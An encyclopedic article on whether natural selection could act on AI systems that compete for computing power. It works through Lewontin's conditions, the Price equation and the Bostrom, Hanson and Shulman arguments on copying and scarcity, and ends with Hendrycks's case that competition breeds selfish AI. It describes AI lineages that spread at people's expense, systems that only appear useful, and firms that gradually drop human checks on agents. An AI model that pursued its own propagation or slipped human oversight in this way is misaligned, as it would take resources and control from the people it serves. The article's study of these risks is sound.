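# Natural selection among AI systems competing for computing power, and whether unenhanced humans could compete

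## What natural selection is and how it could act on AI systems

Natural selection is change in a population that happens because some heritable variants leave more successors than others. Biologists developed the idea for plants and animals, but it does not depend on genes or bodies, and writers have asked since the nineteenth century whether it could also act on machines. An artificial intelligence (AI) system consists of files that computers run, and whoever holds the files can run as many copies as the available hardware allows, but hardware and electricity are scarce. If AI systems differ from one another, their copies and modified versions inherit these differences, and some kinds spread faster than others, then the faster kinds should come to occupy a growing share of the world's computing power, whether or not their makers wanted this.

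Some authors expect natural selection among AI systems to produce systems that spread at people's expense. They doubt that unenhanced humans (people without substantial technological improvements to their minds or bodies) could compete with such systems. Others think that human control of copying, or AI's dependence on human help, would make selection favour systems that serve people. Much of the disagreement is about how selection works and what conditions it requires.

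### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual starting point is a list by the geneticist Richard Lewontin. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, called it perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

- **Variation.** Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
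- **Differential fitness.** Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
- **Heredity.** Parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that also contribute more.

Fitness here means the rate at which a variant leaves successors, not its strength or merit. A textbook chapter, *Evolution and Natural Selection*, recommends reading Lewontin's summary as a conditional statement that a population will evolve if it meets the conditions. Finding out whether a given population meets them requires observation.

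Lewontin pointed out how general the principles are. They don't depend on a particular mechanism of inheritance, so traits can be passed on through culture as well as chromosomes, and they apply to molecules, cells, organisms and populations. They also don't require scarcity. If two strains of bacteria are growing in more broth than they can use and one divides faster, selection still occurs, because the faster strain's share of the total keeps rising.

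His smallest example comes from test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues. They mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced mutants, and under some conditions a mutant that copied faster took over the mixture. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows RNA synthesis. With the chemical present, the original type doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0. Without it, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had an advantage only when the chemical was present.

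### Individuals, reproduction and death among AI systems

To apply the conditions to AI, one has to decide what counts as an individual. It could be a present-day model's *weights*, the long list of numbers that training produces and that determines how the model responds. It could be a *running instance*, a copy of the model working on a particular machine at a particular time. Or it could be the *product line* that the model usually belongs to, which a company sells under one name while replacing the model underneath.

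| Individual | Reproduction | Fitness | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a model | Fine-tuning, distillation, training of a successor | Number of later models that build on it | Developers delete the file or stop building on it |
| Running instance | Start of another copy | Computing power that goes to further copies | The process stops |
| Product line | Release of a new version | Share of users, investment and computing power | Withdrawal without a successor |

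Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. In distillation, developers train a new model to imitate the outputs of an older one.

Philosophers of biology distinguish replicators from interactors. A replicator is something that gets copied, such as a gene. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes an interactor as something that meets the environment as a cohesive whole, in a way that causes some replicators to be copied more than others. An AI model's weights look like replicators, and its running instances look like interactors. Customers' experience with the instances affects which weights a company copies next.

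Published models of AI evolution differ in what they treat as the organism. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the whole trained model, frozen at deployment. It counts the many small adjustments to the weights within one training run as development, like the growth of an embryo. Selection happens when developers keep and build on some model lineages and abandon others. (A lineage is an AI system together with the copies and modified versions that descend from it.) In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), Kenneth Harris of University College London treats each program as an individual, whose fitness is the amount of computing resource that humans choose to allocate to its descendants.

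In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT count AI systems by computing power. They define an AI instance as a fixed amount of compute, enough to run one copy of a reference model, so a larger model counts as several instances. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts from about three months to a year, so one human generation spans between 25 and 120 AI generations.

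A model that a company runs on a million machines is one individual if individuals are counted by weights, and a million or more if they are counted by compute. Selection can also act in opposite directions at different levels. Lewontin describes a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* in which abnormal particles inside the cell crowd out the normal ones, although a mould with only abnormal particles dies. Similarly, a habit that gets an AI instance more computing time from its user might ruin the product line's reputation. For most of the argument about AI, fitness can be defined broadly as the rate at which people or other systems copy an AI system, build upon it, or give it computing power to run.

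Reproduction also takes several forms, which Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, sorts by what the offspring inherits and where variation comes from. Copying the file of weights takes little computation and is exact, so it produces no variation for selection to act on. Fine-tuning the copy adds differences while preserving most of the parent. Training a child model on samples generated by its parent passes on only part of the parent's knowledge. Heredity can be looser still. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that developers who train a model from scratch still reuse architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before, and that one system can imitate another. He calls this condition retention, and holds that it requires only some resemblance between one iteration and the next.

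AI systems can also pass on what they have learned. An animal's acquired skills do not enter the genes of its young, but every copy of a fine-tuned model inherits its new weights. The theory that acquired traits are inherited, named after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, is therefore roughly true of AI. A companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), compares three ways a population could adjust after its environment changes. Under Darwinian evolution, inherited behaviour is fixed and the population must wait for well-adapted individuals to spread, which can take arbitrarily long if they start out rare. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals learn and transmit the improvement. Under what the paper calls agent-directed evolution, they also generate variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. In the model, agent-directed evolution is the fastest and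 Darwinian evolution the slowest, provided that learning works well enough.

Death is where the comparison between AI systems and living things fits least well. An operator can switch a model off and start it again a year later with nothing lost, and Hintze reports that critics of the comparison emphasize this. Hintze answers that Darwinian selection depends on whether offspring reproduce in turn and inherit variation. For the purposes of selection, a lineage is dead when it leaves no further successors. An archived file is therefore more like a dormant seed, and an AI lineage that has vanished from use could return as long as someone keeps a copy.

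### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

Lewontin's conditions establish that a population will change, but not by how much. To calculate the amount, biologists use an equation that George Price published in 1972. It splits the change in any trait's average value into two parts. One part comes from selection, and is large when the trait goes together with high fitness. The other comes from imperfect inheritance, when successors differ on average from their parents.

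Harris gives a derivation that takes a few lines. Let a population contain several types, numbered $n$. Type $n$ makes up a share $x_n$ of the population, has fitness $f_n$, and has the value $z_n$ for some trait. Write $\bar f$ and $\bar z$ for the population averages. After one round of reproduction, but before any changes in the offspring, the share of type $n$ is

$$x_n^{\mathrm{sel}} = \frac{f_n}{\bar f}\,x_n .$$

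A type with above-average fitness gains share and a type with below-average fitness loses it. Now let $z'_n$ be the average trait value among the offspring of type $n$. The new population average is the sum of $x_n^{\mathrm{sel}} z'_n$ over all types. Subtracting the old average and rearranging gives the Price equation:

$$\bar z(t+1)-\bar z(t)=\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\frac{f}{\bar f},\,z\right)+\sum_n x_n^{\mathrm{sel}}\,(z'_n-z_n).$$

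The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}$, is the selection term, and it measures how far fitness and the trait rise and fall together across the population. The sum that follows is the mutation term, where "mutation" means any source of difference between parents and offspring, including deliberate redesign. No symbol in the equation refers to genes, so Hendrycks and others apply it to software.

The trait can be anything measurable, and so it can be fitness itself. Put $f$ in place of $z$, assume that offspring exactly resemble their parents, and the mutation term vanishes. What remains is a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician Ronald Fisher stated in 1930:

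$$\bar f(t+1)-\bar f(t)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\bar f}\;\ge\;0 .$$

Without mutation, average fitness never falls, because its rate of change is proportional to the variance in fitness, which cannot be negative. It stops rising only when every remaining type has the same fitness. With enough mutation, average fitness can fall, which matters a great deal for AI systems that redesign themselves.

For example, if two AI lineages each hold half of the computing power in use, and one grows by a factor of 1.1 per generation and the other by 1.2, average fitness is initially 1.15. After one generation, the faster lineage's share is 0.5 × 1.2 / 1.15, or 52.2%. Average fitness is then 0.522 × 1.2 + 0.478 × 1.1, or about 1.1522, a rise of roughly 0.0022. Fisher's theorem gives the same figure. Each lineage's fitness is 0.05 from the mean, so the variance is 0.0025, and 0.0025 / 1.15 is about 0.0022.

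The difference is small after one generation, but it compounds. The ratio of the faster lineage to the slower one grows by a factor of 1.2/1.1, or about 9%, each generation. The faster lineage holds 70% of the total after 10 generations, more than 90% after 26, and nearly 99% after 50. With unlimited hardware, the slower lineage has by then grown to 117 times its original size, much like the slower bacteria in Lewontin's broth. Under bounded growth, where the total amount of hardware cannot increase, one lineage can gain hardware only if another loses it. The shares change in the same way, but the slower lineage shrinks from the start, losing about 4% of its hardware in the first generation.

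The mutation term matters as much as the selection term for anyone who wants to influence the outcome. Suppose the slower lineage is slower because its systems spend some of their resources on helping people. Give helpful systems a trait value of 1 and the others 0. The average begins at 0.5, and the selection term, −0.025/1.15, lowers it to about 0.478 in one generation. If developers also retrain one in every twenty-four of the unhelpful lineage's successors to be helpful, the mutation term is about +0.022, which cancels the selection term, and the average stays at 0.5. The figures are invented, but a trait can persist despite selection against it if whoever makes the successors restores it in every generation.

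When conditions vary over time, a lineage's long-run success depends on the typical product of its growth factors, not their average, because growth factors multiply. A lineage that doubles in half of all generations and shrinks to 0.4 of its size in the other half has an average growth factor of 1.2. But one good and one bad generation together multiply its size by 0.8, so it dwindles while a rival with a steady factor of 1.1 grows. Biologists and economists therefore compare lineages by the average logarithm of the growth factor. By that measure, a habit that otherwise slows growth can be a net benefit if it protects a lineage from rare disasters. Lo and Zhao's analysis of coexistence depends on this possibility.

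### Selection without intention, and which traits win

The equations contain no term for what an individual wants. Spiegelman's RNA molecules did not want to multiply, and a chatbot need not want to either. If a company expands the systems that customers prefer, the traits that make customers prefer them will become more common. Writers on the subject call something "selfish" if it tends to increase its own propagation at others' expense, whether or not it aims to. Hendrycks's example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that gets into grazing animals by making an ant climb a blade of grass. The fluke has no malice, and its behaviour spread because flukes that behaved this way left more descendants.

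These conditions do not by themselves imply that AI systems subject to selection must become like flukes. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich observe in *The Selfish Machine* that a population can meet all three conditions regardless of where the variation comes from and who or what decides which variants reproduce. Dogs vary, pass on their temperament and reproduce at unequal rates, and their temperament has followed the wishes of the people who controlled their reproduction. Many breeds became meek because breeders killed aggressive animals or prevented them from breeding, while other breeders wanted fighting dogs and bred those instead.

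Predicting which traits will spread requires knowing what raises fitness in the particular environment, such as whether the test tube contains the inhibiting chemical. In commercial AI, useful systems are more likely to find buyers, but Hendrycks notes that systems that only appear useful are too. How well buyers, developers and regulators can tell the two apart is an empirical question, but the three conditions hold whether or not they can.

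### From Butler to the present dispute

The idea that machines might evolve and displace people is almost as old as Darwin's theory. The English writer Samuel Butler acquired the *Origin of Species* soon after he emigrated to New Zealand, according to the historical chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin*. On 13 June 1863 he published a letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, in the Christchurch newspaper The Press under the name Cellarius. He proposed that usefulness to man acts on machines as natural selection acts on plants and animals. He predicted that man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and would probably be treated kindly, since machines depend on people to make, feed and repair them. Butler allowed that machines might one day acquire reproductive organs of their own, and closed by urging the destruction of every machine. In *Artificial Life* (1990), a paper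 published in a 1991 collection, the physicist J. Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin expected artificial organisms to emerge within fifty to a hundred years. They saw a forerunner in computer viruses, which copied themselves but still changed mainly when human programmers altered them, since random alterations almost always broke the code. They expected later organisms to modify their own designs and evolve very fast by Lamarckian means. Farmer and Belin thought this could lead to competition with humans, and wanted people to shape the process while they still could.

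Interest revived in 2023 with Hendrycks's paper, when companies were already releasing successive generations of capable models. Boudry and Friederich replied to it directly. Boudry restated their case for general readers in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), but granted that selection is known to produce selfish and aggressive creatures and that it works in software as well as in living things. The mathematical models by Harris and by Lo and Zhao date from 2026, as do Hintze's experiments with small self-replicating language models.

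One view is that when resources can no longer grow as fast as AI populations could, whatever copies itself fastest will end up with most of them, and humans, who reproduce slowly, will be displaced. Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between armies already selects for selfish AI. Boudry and Friederich answer that humans breed AI systems much as they breed dogs, so selfishness need not evolve unless the systems begin to reproduce outside human control. Lo and Zhao hold that selection can favour AI lineages that help people, provided those lineages still need human support and humans direct it to the ones that have helped them.

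## The argument that limited resources favour whatever copies itself fastest

The argument from scarcity developed between 1994 and 2010, before any AI system could do much paid work, so it was mostly about uploads, which are working computer emulations of particular human brains. The economist Hanson (1994) set out the economics in *If Uploads Come First*. The philosopher Bostrom (2004) used that economics in *The Future of Human Evolution* to argue that unrestrained competition could remove everything people value from the future. He did not predict this, but he saw no good evidence for ruling it out.

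Hanson assumed that engineers would learn to copy brains before they learned to write intelligent software, but the opposite happened. However, the argument requires only copyable software that can do a person's work, and Bostrom already applied his claim about the speed of copying to AI.

### Why income per copy would fall

Bostrom begins by observing that couples in rich countries have fewer children than they could support. Few men donate to sperm banks, although a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every one that accepted him. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that human desires evolved in conditions that no longer hold and do not maximize the number of descendants now. If technology and society stood still, he would expect selection to increase the number of children people have. People might come to want offspring for their own sake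 or to dislike contraception, or large families might spread through culture. He cites the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect whose women bore nine children on average.

Biology also limits how fast the population can grow. A couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes some fifteen years to mature. According to Bostrom, these two limits explain why the economist Thomas Malthus has looked wrong for two centuries. Malthus argued that higher incomes would lead workers to raise more children, until wages fell back to their earlier level. Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population, as it has lately.

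Copying removes both limits. A copied upload needs no childhood and starts with its original's job skills, so Bostrom thinks such a population could double in days or less. Growth also doesn't require many uploads to want copies. Hanson imagines someone offering to pay for a copy of an upload who practises contract law. She agrees if the copy's wages would give it a life she considers worth living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy could borrow the money for its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. Copying continues until the wage falls to the lowest she would accept. Most lawyers may refuse to work for that wage, but a few who accept are enough, provided there are still too many of them to agree to keep wages up. A large fraction of all contract lawyers may then end up as copies of one person.

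Hanson later told Gizmodo that the wage for each job would fall to the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus a share of the training cost and whatever extra payment it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. That could be far less than people who have not uploaded need to live.

As wages fall, the population also fills with uploads who will work for the least and who value life even when it is hard, because copies keep their original's preferences. Hanson expects investors to speed this up, because uploads with extreme and pliable preferences are the most likely to repay their loans.

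The remaining premise is that production cannot keep pace with copying. Bostrom notes that even a civilization expanding in all directions at the speed of light gains resources only polynomially, at a rate of roughly $t^2$, while an unrestrained population grows exponentially. The civilization's territory is a sphere whose volume grows as $t^3$, so it is growing by about 3% a year after 100 years of expansion and by about 0.3% a year after 1,000. A population that doubled only once a century would be growing faster than its territory after about 430 years. Bostrom concludes that unless something restrains copying, average income must fall until most copies can no longer afford to reproduce often. A welfare programme that guaranteed every upload a minimum income while allowing unlimited copying would quickly go bankrupt.

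Wages need not fall at once. In the simple growth model of Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines at first do the few jobs they are best at and make human workers more productive, so wages rise. Later, machines take over most jobs, and wages can fall as fast as computer prices. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* adds that technical progress could hold wages up for some time by making labour more productive. Progress is likely to slow eventually, and land and energy would then be the limits, since investment cannot create more of them.

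Hanson qualifies the claim that selection favours whatever copies itself fastest. Uploads who are reluctant to copy themselves lose ground, but those who copy wildly because they like company also lose out in the long run, because they become numerous for a while and then run short of money to buy hardware. Selection favours the lineages that earn the highest long-term return and spend it on further copies. These lineages also spend on skills, and on leisure where it makes them more productive.

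### What a fixed pool adds

Suppose that a million machines run two kinds of AI system. The common kind holds 99% of them. A variant holds the other 1% but leaves 5% more copies per generation. The ratio of the variant to the common kind then grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation. To reach 99% of the pool, the variant must raise that ratio from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 99² or 9,801. The number of generations is

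$$n=\frac{\ln 9801}{\ln 1.05}\approx 188 .$$

The faster copier takes 94 generations to reach half the pool and another 94 to reach 99%. At one generation a week, the replacement takes under four years. At Lo and Zhao's three months to a year per AI generation, it would take 47 to 188 years. At human generations of 25 years, it takes about 4,700 years, so a few centuries of small families are not evidence that selection has stopped.

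The common kind still works as well as it did at the start, but it has fallen from 990,000 machines to about 10,000. With unlimited hardware, it would have lost share without losing machines. The most realistic case is probably in between, where hardware grows more slowly than the copies could. The table compares a fixed pool of hardware with one that doubles every year, at one generation a week.

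| Week | Variant's share | Common kind's machines, fixed pool | Common kind's machines, pool doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 990,000 | 990,000 |
| 50 | 10% | 896,000 | 1,745,000 |
| 74 | 27% | 728,000 | 1,952,000 |
| 94 | 50% | 502,000 | 1,758,000 |
| 150 | 94% | 62,000 | 455,000 |
| 188 | 99% | 10,000 | 125,000 |

In the growing pool the common kind nearly doubles its hardware over the first seventeen months, and anyone counting its machines would think it was thriving. Then it declines. A pool that doubles every year grows by 1.34% a week. The common kind's share falls by roughly 5% a week multiplied by the variant's share, so it begins to lose machines once the variant holds about 27%. Only a pool that grew by 5% a week, doubling every fourteen weeks or so, would protect it throughout. Growth therefore doesn't have to stop before slow lineages lose absolute numbers. It only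 has to be slower than the copying advantage of their rivals. (Bostrom counts a lineage as outcompeted in one sense if it dies out and in another if only its share keeps falling.)

The calculation assumes that the 5% advantage lasts for all 188 generations and that the common kind never adopts whatever makes the variant copy itself faster.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

In the scenario Bostrom calls the Mindless Outsourcers, engineers learn to separate an upload's mental functions and connect them with functions from other minds. An upload who needs to do her accounts rents time on an arithmetic module. Later she hires a language module to put her thoughts into words, and finally an executive module that examines her goals and manages her affairs. Each step saves resources. Uploads who insist on doing everything themselves are less efficient, and over time they lose to those who outsource.

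Bostrom allows that the most efficient bundle of functions might be about the size of a human mind, for example if a mathematics module worked well only with the language module it had developed alongside. But he sees no compelling reason to expect this, since the human mind may be the best design only for a system built from neurons. The outcome could be a rich and technically brilliant society in which nobody is conscious, which he calls in a sense "uninhabited". He objects to the loss of beings whose welfare matters, not to minds that run on silicon.

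This loss could be hard to notice. A person who gave up a millionth of what she valued about her own mind to double the rest would be making an excellent bargain. She could keep making such bargains until very little of her was left, even though none of them would be an obvious mistake.

In the other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers remain conscious but have no time for anything except drab, repetitive labour. Bostrom observes that people enjoy humour, love, games, art and friendship because the tendency to enjoy them was adaptive for their ancestors. He asks why anyone should be confident that it will be adaptive for their successors.

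Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt the hope that play and art would survive as advertising. The hope rests on a comparison with the peacock's tail, a handicap that only a healthy bird can bear and therefore a reliable signal of health. Much human display may work in the same way. Bostrom's first reason is that many such displays attract mates, which uploads don't need in order to reproduce. Second, advanced minds could prove their qualities more efficiently, as people do today when they show lenders bank statements instead of Rolex watches. An auditor might even inspect a mind directly. Third, a wasteful signal need not be worth anything in itself. The Kwakiutl of the American Northwest destroyed great quantities of wealth at potlatch ceremonies to show the standing of their chiefs. *Losing the Future*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues more generally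 that human emotions are useful but that there are other and probably better ways to do what they do, so a feature like happiness will persist mainly if some agent wants it to.

Unlike the outsourcing scenario, the scenario of endless work rests on the questionable assumption that work must be unpleasant. Work may be unpleasant now because modern careers require people to plan over much longer periods than their motives evolved for. Designers who could alter minds might correct this mismatch, so that a population could work all the time and enjoy it. Work might also run out once every accessible resource was in use, since more effort would gain nothing. The survivors could then use their resources however they liked, unless they needed them all for defence.

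How quickly selection removes a valued trait depends on how much the trait disadvantages its owner. If the disadvantage is 5% per generation, a variant without the trait goes from 1% of a fixed pool to 99% in 188 generations. If it is 0.1%, the same change takes about 9,200 generations, or some 176 years at one generation a week. People who noticed the variant at 1% would then have many decades to agree on a response, and they would give up little by keeping to it. If the trait were consciousness, and it doubled the cost of a worker, they would have only a few weeks.

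### Groups of copies that sacrifice their members

In Hanson's labour market, each upload acts in its own interest and considers whether a copy of itself would have a life worth living. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that such individuals would lose to groups of copies whose members let the group delete them. He calls these groups superorganisms, by analogy with ant colonies.

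Much of the advantage is higher productivity. Human performance varies with fatigue, boredom and distraction. A superorganism could save an emulation at its best moment, run a new copy of that state for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates this might multiply output severalfold on tasks under an hour. The superorganism could also teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, keep the few that learned best and delete the others to free their hardware. A worker who feared deletion would try to escape either arrangement.

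Trust is another advantage, because copies of one saved state begin with the same loyalties and the group can test that state as thoroughly as it likes. Experience might later change a copy's values, but members who accept deletion after a limited time are deleted before that happens.

In a competitive market these advantages would not have to be large. Emulations would be copied until their wages only just covered the rent on their hardware. Shulman points out that a lineage with a modest lead in productivity could then outbid the others for hardware, and those who lived on wages could not afford to exist. Because its members share values, a superorganism could also limit the number of copies it made of an emulation with an improved skill, and spend the profit on more research. An ordinary emulation with the same skill would copy itself freely and drive down the skill's price.

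The same willingness would matter in war. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other with a surprise attack, although retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Individuals who care about their own survival would face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism would rebuild its lost members on captured hardware, so it would have much less reason not to attack.

Some human minds might agree to this. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives. A market that copied the most willing minds would need only a few of them at the start. With AI systems, it may not even be necessary to find willing minds. Developers already start thousands of instances of one model from the same saved state and end them when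 the task is done, and this practice does not require the instances to overcome a fear of death.

Shulman's argument changes what the scarcity argument predicts. If he is right, the winners are lineages that limit their own copying, at least for a time, because coordination brings them more than numbers would. (He thinks superorganisms could also staff a singleton, a single highest authority that could stop the competition, which is Bostrom's preferred remedy.)

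### Races for unclaimed resources

A civilization that ran out of resources at home could look for more elsewhere. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, asks what selection would do to the colonists. He assumes that they differ in their preferences, that nobody can enforce ownership of an empty star system, and that the process continues for long enough. Colonists land at an "oasis" such as a star, build up capital there and launch "seeds" to other oases. At the front of the wave, the colonists who remain are by definition the ones who advanced fastest. Their behaviour solves a maximization problem:

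$$\max\ \frac{x}{T}\quad\text{such that}\quad \frac{R}{C\,A}\ \ge\ 1 .$$

Here $x$ is the distance from one colony to the next and $T$ is the time between generations, so $x/T$ is the speed of the wave. $R$ is the amount of resources a colony has for seeds when it launches them and $C$ is the amount each seed takes, so $R/C$ is the number of seeds. $A$ is the number that must set out for one to survive the journey. The condition requires each colony to found at least one successor on average, and in the solution it founds exactly one. If colonies at the front averaged two successors, some of them could launch earlier, accept fewer survivors and become the new front.

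In this model, colonists at the frontier grow rapidly at each oasis and suffer enormous losses between oases. Hanson compares the wave to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. The colonists would use star systems to go slightly faster, and those who stopped to build something lasting would fall behind.

However, pursuing other goals might barely slow a colonist. A civilization that wanted to fill the galaxies with happy people could send out the same seeds as its rivals, with added instructions to start creating happy people once there was nowhere left to go. A seed must carry a vast amount of technical information anyway. If the extra instructions slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would trail by a hundredth of a light year after a journey of ten billion light years, and ordinary accidents would matter far more. In an infinite universe, even that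 delay would eventually decide the race, but the expansion of the universe leaves only a limited number of galaxies within reach. Selection also needs generations, and *Space Races* notes that Hanson's colonists go through very many because they make short hops, whereas seeds that cross great distances directly would go through few.

Carlsmith (2025), in the talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, explains how the plan of racing now and doing good later could fail. He imagines agents he calls locusts, which want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. If burning a whole galaxy makes their next hop 1% faster, they will burn it. A civilization that wants galaxies for some other purpose has to ask what would be left after racing the locusts. It could reach an agreement with a rival that wanted to turn galaxies into paperclips, since both would prefer not to burn them, but locusts like the burning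 and have no reason to agree. Carlsmith does not claim to know how much speed the burning would add, which is a question for physics.

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a different objection in an email exchange with Hanson in March 1998. Dai suggested that regions would have to race only along their borders, so their interiors might escape the race. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said that someone would have to work out a model to find out. He also conceded in his paper that slower waves of colonists with quite different preferences might follow the first, and that he had not considered them much.

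### Whether numbers bring power

Farming is the best historical evidence that a way of life can spread by supporting more people, even if it leaves them worse off. Assadi notes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that early farmers were sicker and worse nourished than the hunter-gatherers around them. But an acre of crops fed more people than an acre of forest, and farming societies tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years nearly everybody became a farmer, although probably few would have chosen this for humanity if they could have.

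Software differs from this case because, as a participant in a December 1999 email discussion with Hanson pointed out, one program may be able to do thousands of jobs at once. A lineage's share of computing power is therefore a better measure of its success than its number of copies. That share can grow while the number of separate minds falls.

Power also depends on income, because copies that earn only enough to pay for their hardware have nothing left for lobbying, weapons or land. Hanson expects total wealth to rise even as wages fall, so people who own shares in the firms that lend to uploads could stop working and still get richer. In his account, those who decline to copy themselves leave "a rich but marginalized lineage". A later summary of his view at Econlib describes a few humans living well above subsistence among machines that earn only enough to keep running. This requires the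 machines to keep respecting human property, and Bostrom doubts that property rights would hold against much more powerful competitors. Large numbers bring power if nobody protects what others own, or if the copies can act together, which Shulman's superorganisms could do but Hanson's indebted lawyers probably could not.

### How soon growth would have to slow

Econlib (2009) quotes Hanson as saying that present growth rates cannot continue for ten thousand more years. The arithmetic supports him. An economy that doubles every fifteen years would double 667 times in that period and grow by a factor of about 10²⁰⁰, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, extrapolates from earlier accelerations and suggests that the economy might start doubling every two weeks within this century. Growth at that rate would reach its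 limits far sooner.

As the table shows, scarcity begins when copying outpaces the supply of hardware. This can happen in any year when demand for copies exceeds what chip factories can deliver, so scarcity can matter for policy even if the ultimate limits on resources are thousands of years away.

A better reason to think that selection might not act soon is that it takes time, and conditions have been changing too fast for it to work. Assadi argues that practices suited to one level of technology cannot take over before the next level arrives, and that this may be why many practices that look like handicaps survive in the modern world, such as the tendency of countries to restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. If technological change slowed down, selection would have time to finish. By that reasoning, the 188 generations in the example would be too long if the favoured trait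 changed every ten generations, but not if it stopped changing.

### How slow reproducers might persist

In *Why Might the Future Be Good?*, the alignment researcher Christiano (2013) rejects the idea that selection favours self-interest. He argues that anyone who cares about the distant future, whatever their motive, has reason to survive, gather resources and keep rivals from taking everything. Someone who wants a universe of happy people would therefore begin the same way as someone who wants a universe of copies of himself. On this view, selection favours patience, and people who care only about their own near future gradually lose influence to those who plan for later centuries.

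Christiano argues that this has not been obvious in nature because animals don't reason backwards from distant goals, so evolution had to give them direct urges to feed and breed. He says parents also cannot pass on their values reliably, and a charitable foundation drifts towards the values of the people it hires. Machines that planned well and transmitted their goals exactly would avoid both problems. A commenter replied that machines with such stable goals might be less efficient than messier designs and lose to them before the long run arrived. Christiano granted that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence. He put the chance of handling this above 50% but below 90%.

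His argument depends on the assumption that agents with good values can copy any strategy that works for others. Carlsmith lists several ways this assumption could fail besides locusts. Some agents refuse to lie or steal, or have frail biological humans to protect. Some spend resources keeping their values stable, while their rivals do not care about doing so. He also warns against imagining a single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. A slow reproducer may therefore survive where copying speed matters less.

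A strong defensive advantage could create such surroundings. In his later work on colonization, Hanson assumes that a moderately developed oasis can hold off invaders with far fewer resources than the invaders use. If so, slow reproducers who settled early could keep what they had while faster ones took everything else. Assadi treats a strong defensive advantage as one of three conditions that could let humanity ignore competitive pressure, along with a world government and firm agreements between states. Carlsmith is not confident that defence would have the advantage in space, though he says people often tell him that they are.

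### Hanson's more favourable view

Bostrom and Hanson agree on most of the mechanism, but Hanson is far less troubled by the result. The frontier colonists he describes lead lives as hard as those of wild animals or most people in history, but he thinks they "can still find value, nobility, and happiness in their lives". In *Earth: A Status Report* he accepts that evolution will keep changing his descendants, including their values where necessary. In 1994 he argued that low wages would not be a misfortune for heavily copied uploads, because their choices would show that they preferred many poorer copies to a single rich one, much as parents give up money and leisure to have children.

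Hal Finney, a computer scientist, objected to this last argument in an email discussion in July 2000. An upload who makes a copy lowers the wages of every other upload, but does not consider that when deciding. All the uploads may make the choice that suits them best and still end up with a result that none of them likes. Because of this ordinary externality, the number of copies proves very little about whether the copies are glad of the outcome.

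A world of relentless competitors might still be less bleak than Bostrom's scenarios. Carlsmith observes that even these competitors would have to build spaceships, so they would need to be intelligent and keep learning. They might also keep changing their strategies and remain as varied as an ecosystem. Selection for capable minds would preserve consciousness if it comes with any mind that can model itself and its surroundings, but would tend to remove it if a mind can do the same work without it using fewer resources. Carlsmith considers the question open, but thinks a very bad outcome is plausible enough that people should not simply let such a world happen.

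## The argument that market and military competition breeds selfish AI

Bostrom, Hanson and Shulman were writing about a world with more copies than hardware to run them. The version of the argument that revived the debate in 2023 starts at an earlier stage, when companies and armies have to choose which AI systems to use. Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. Some developers may build altruistic systems, but he expects others to build less altruistic ones that will outcompete them.

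Hendrycks does not claim to know how future AI will work, but he thinks the general logic of selection still allows predictions about it, just as people could predict eclipses before they fully understood gravity. He also accepts that selection needs competition, so coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent the outcome. In later lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) writes more bluntly that "some amount of misalignment is inevitable given natural selection", where misalignment means system behaviour that departs from what people intended.

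### Why competitors would give up control

Hendrycks illustrates the first premise with a story about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. At first, companies give them small jobs such as writing emails, and employees check the results. After months without a correction, the checking looks like a waste of money. A firm that gave its agent detailed instructions for advertisements finds that vague ones work just as well. Eventually the agents have bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. This can happen even if no manager wants it, because a manager who keeps checking has higher costs than a rival who has stopped. Hendrycks expects governments to face the same pressure from other governments.

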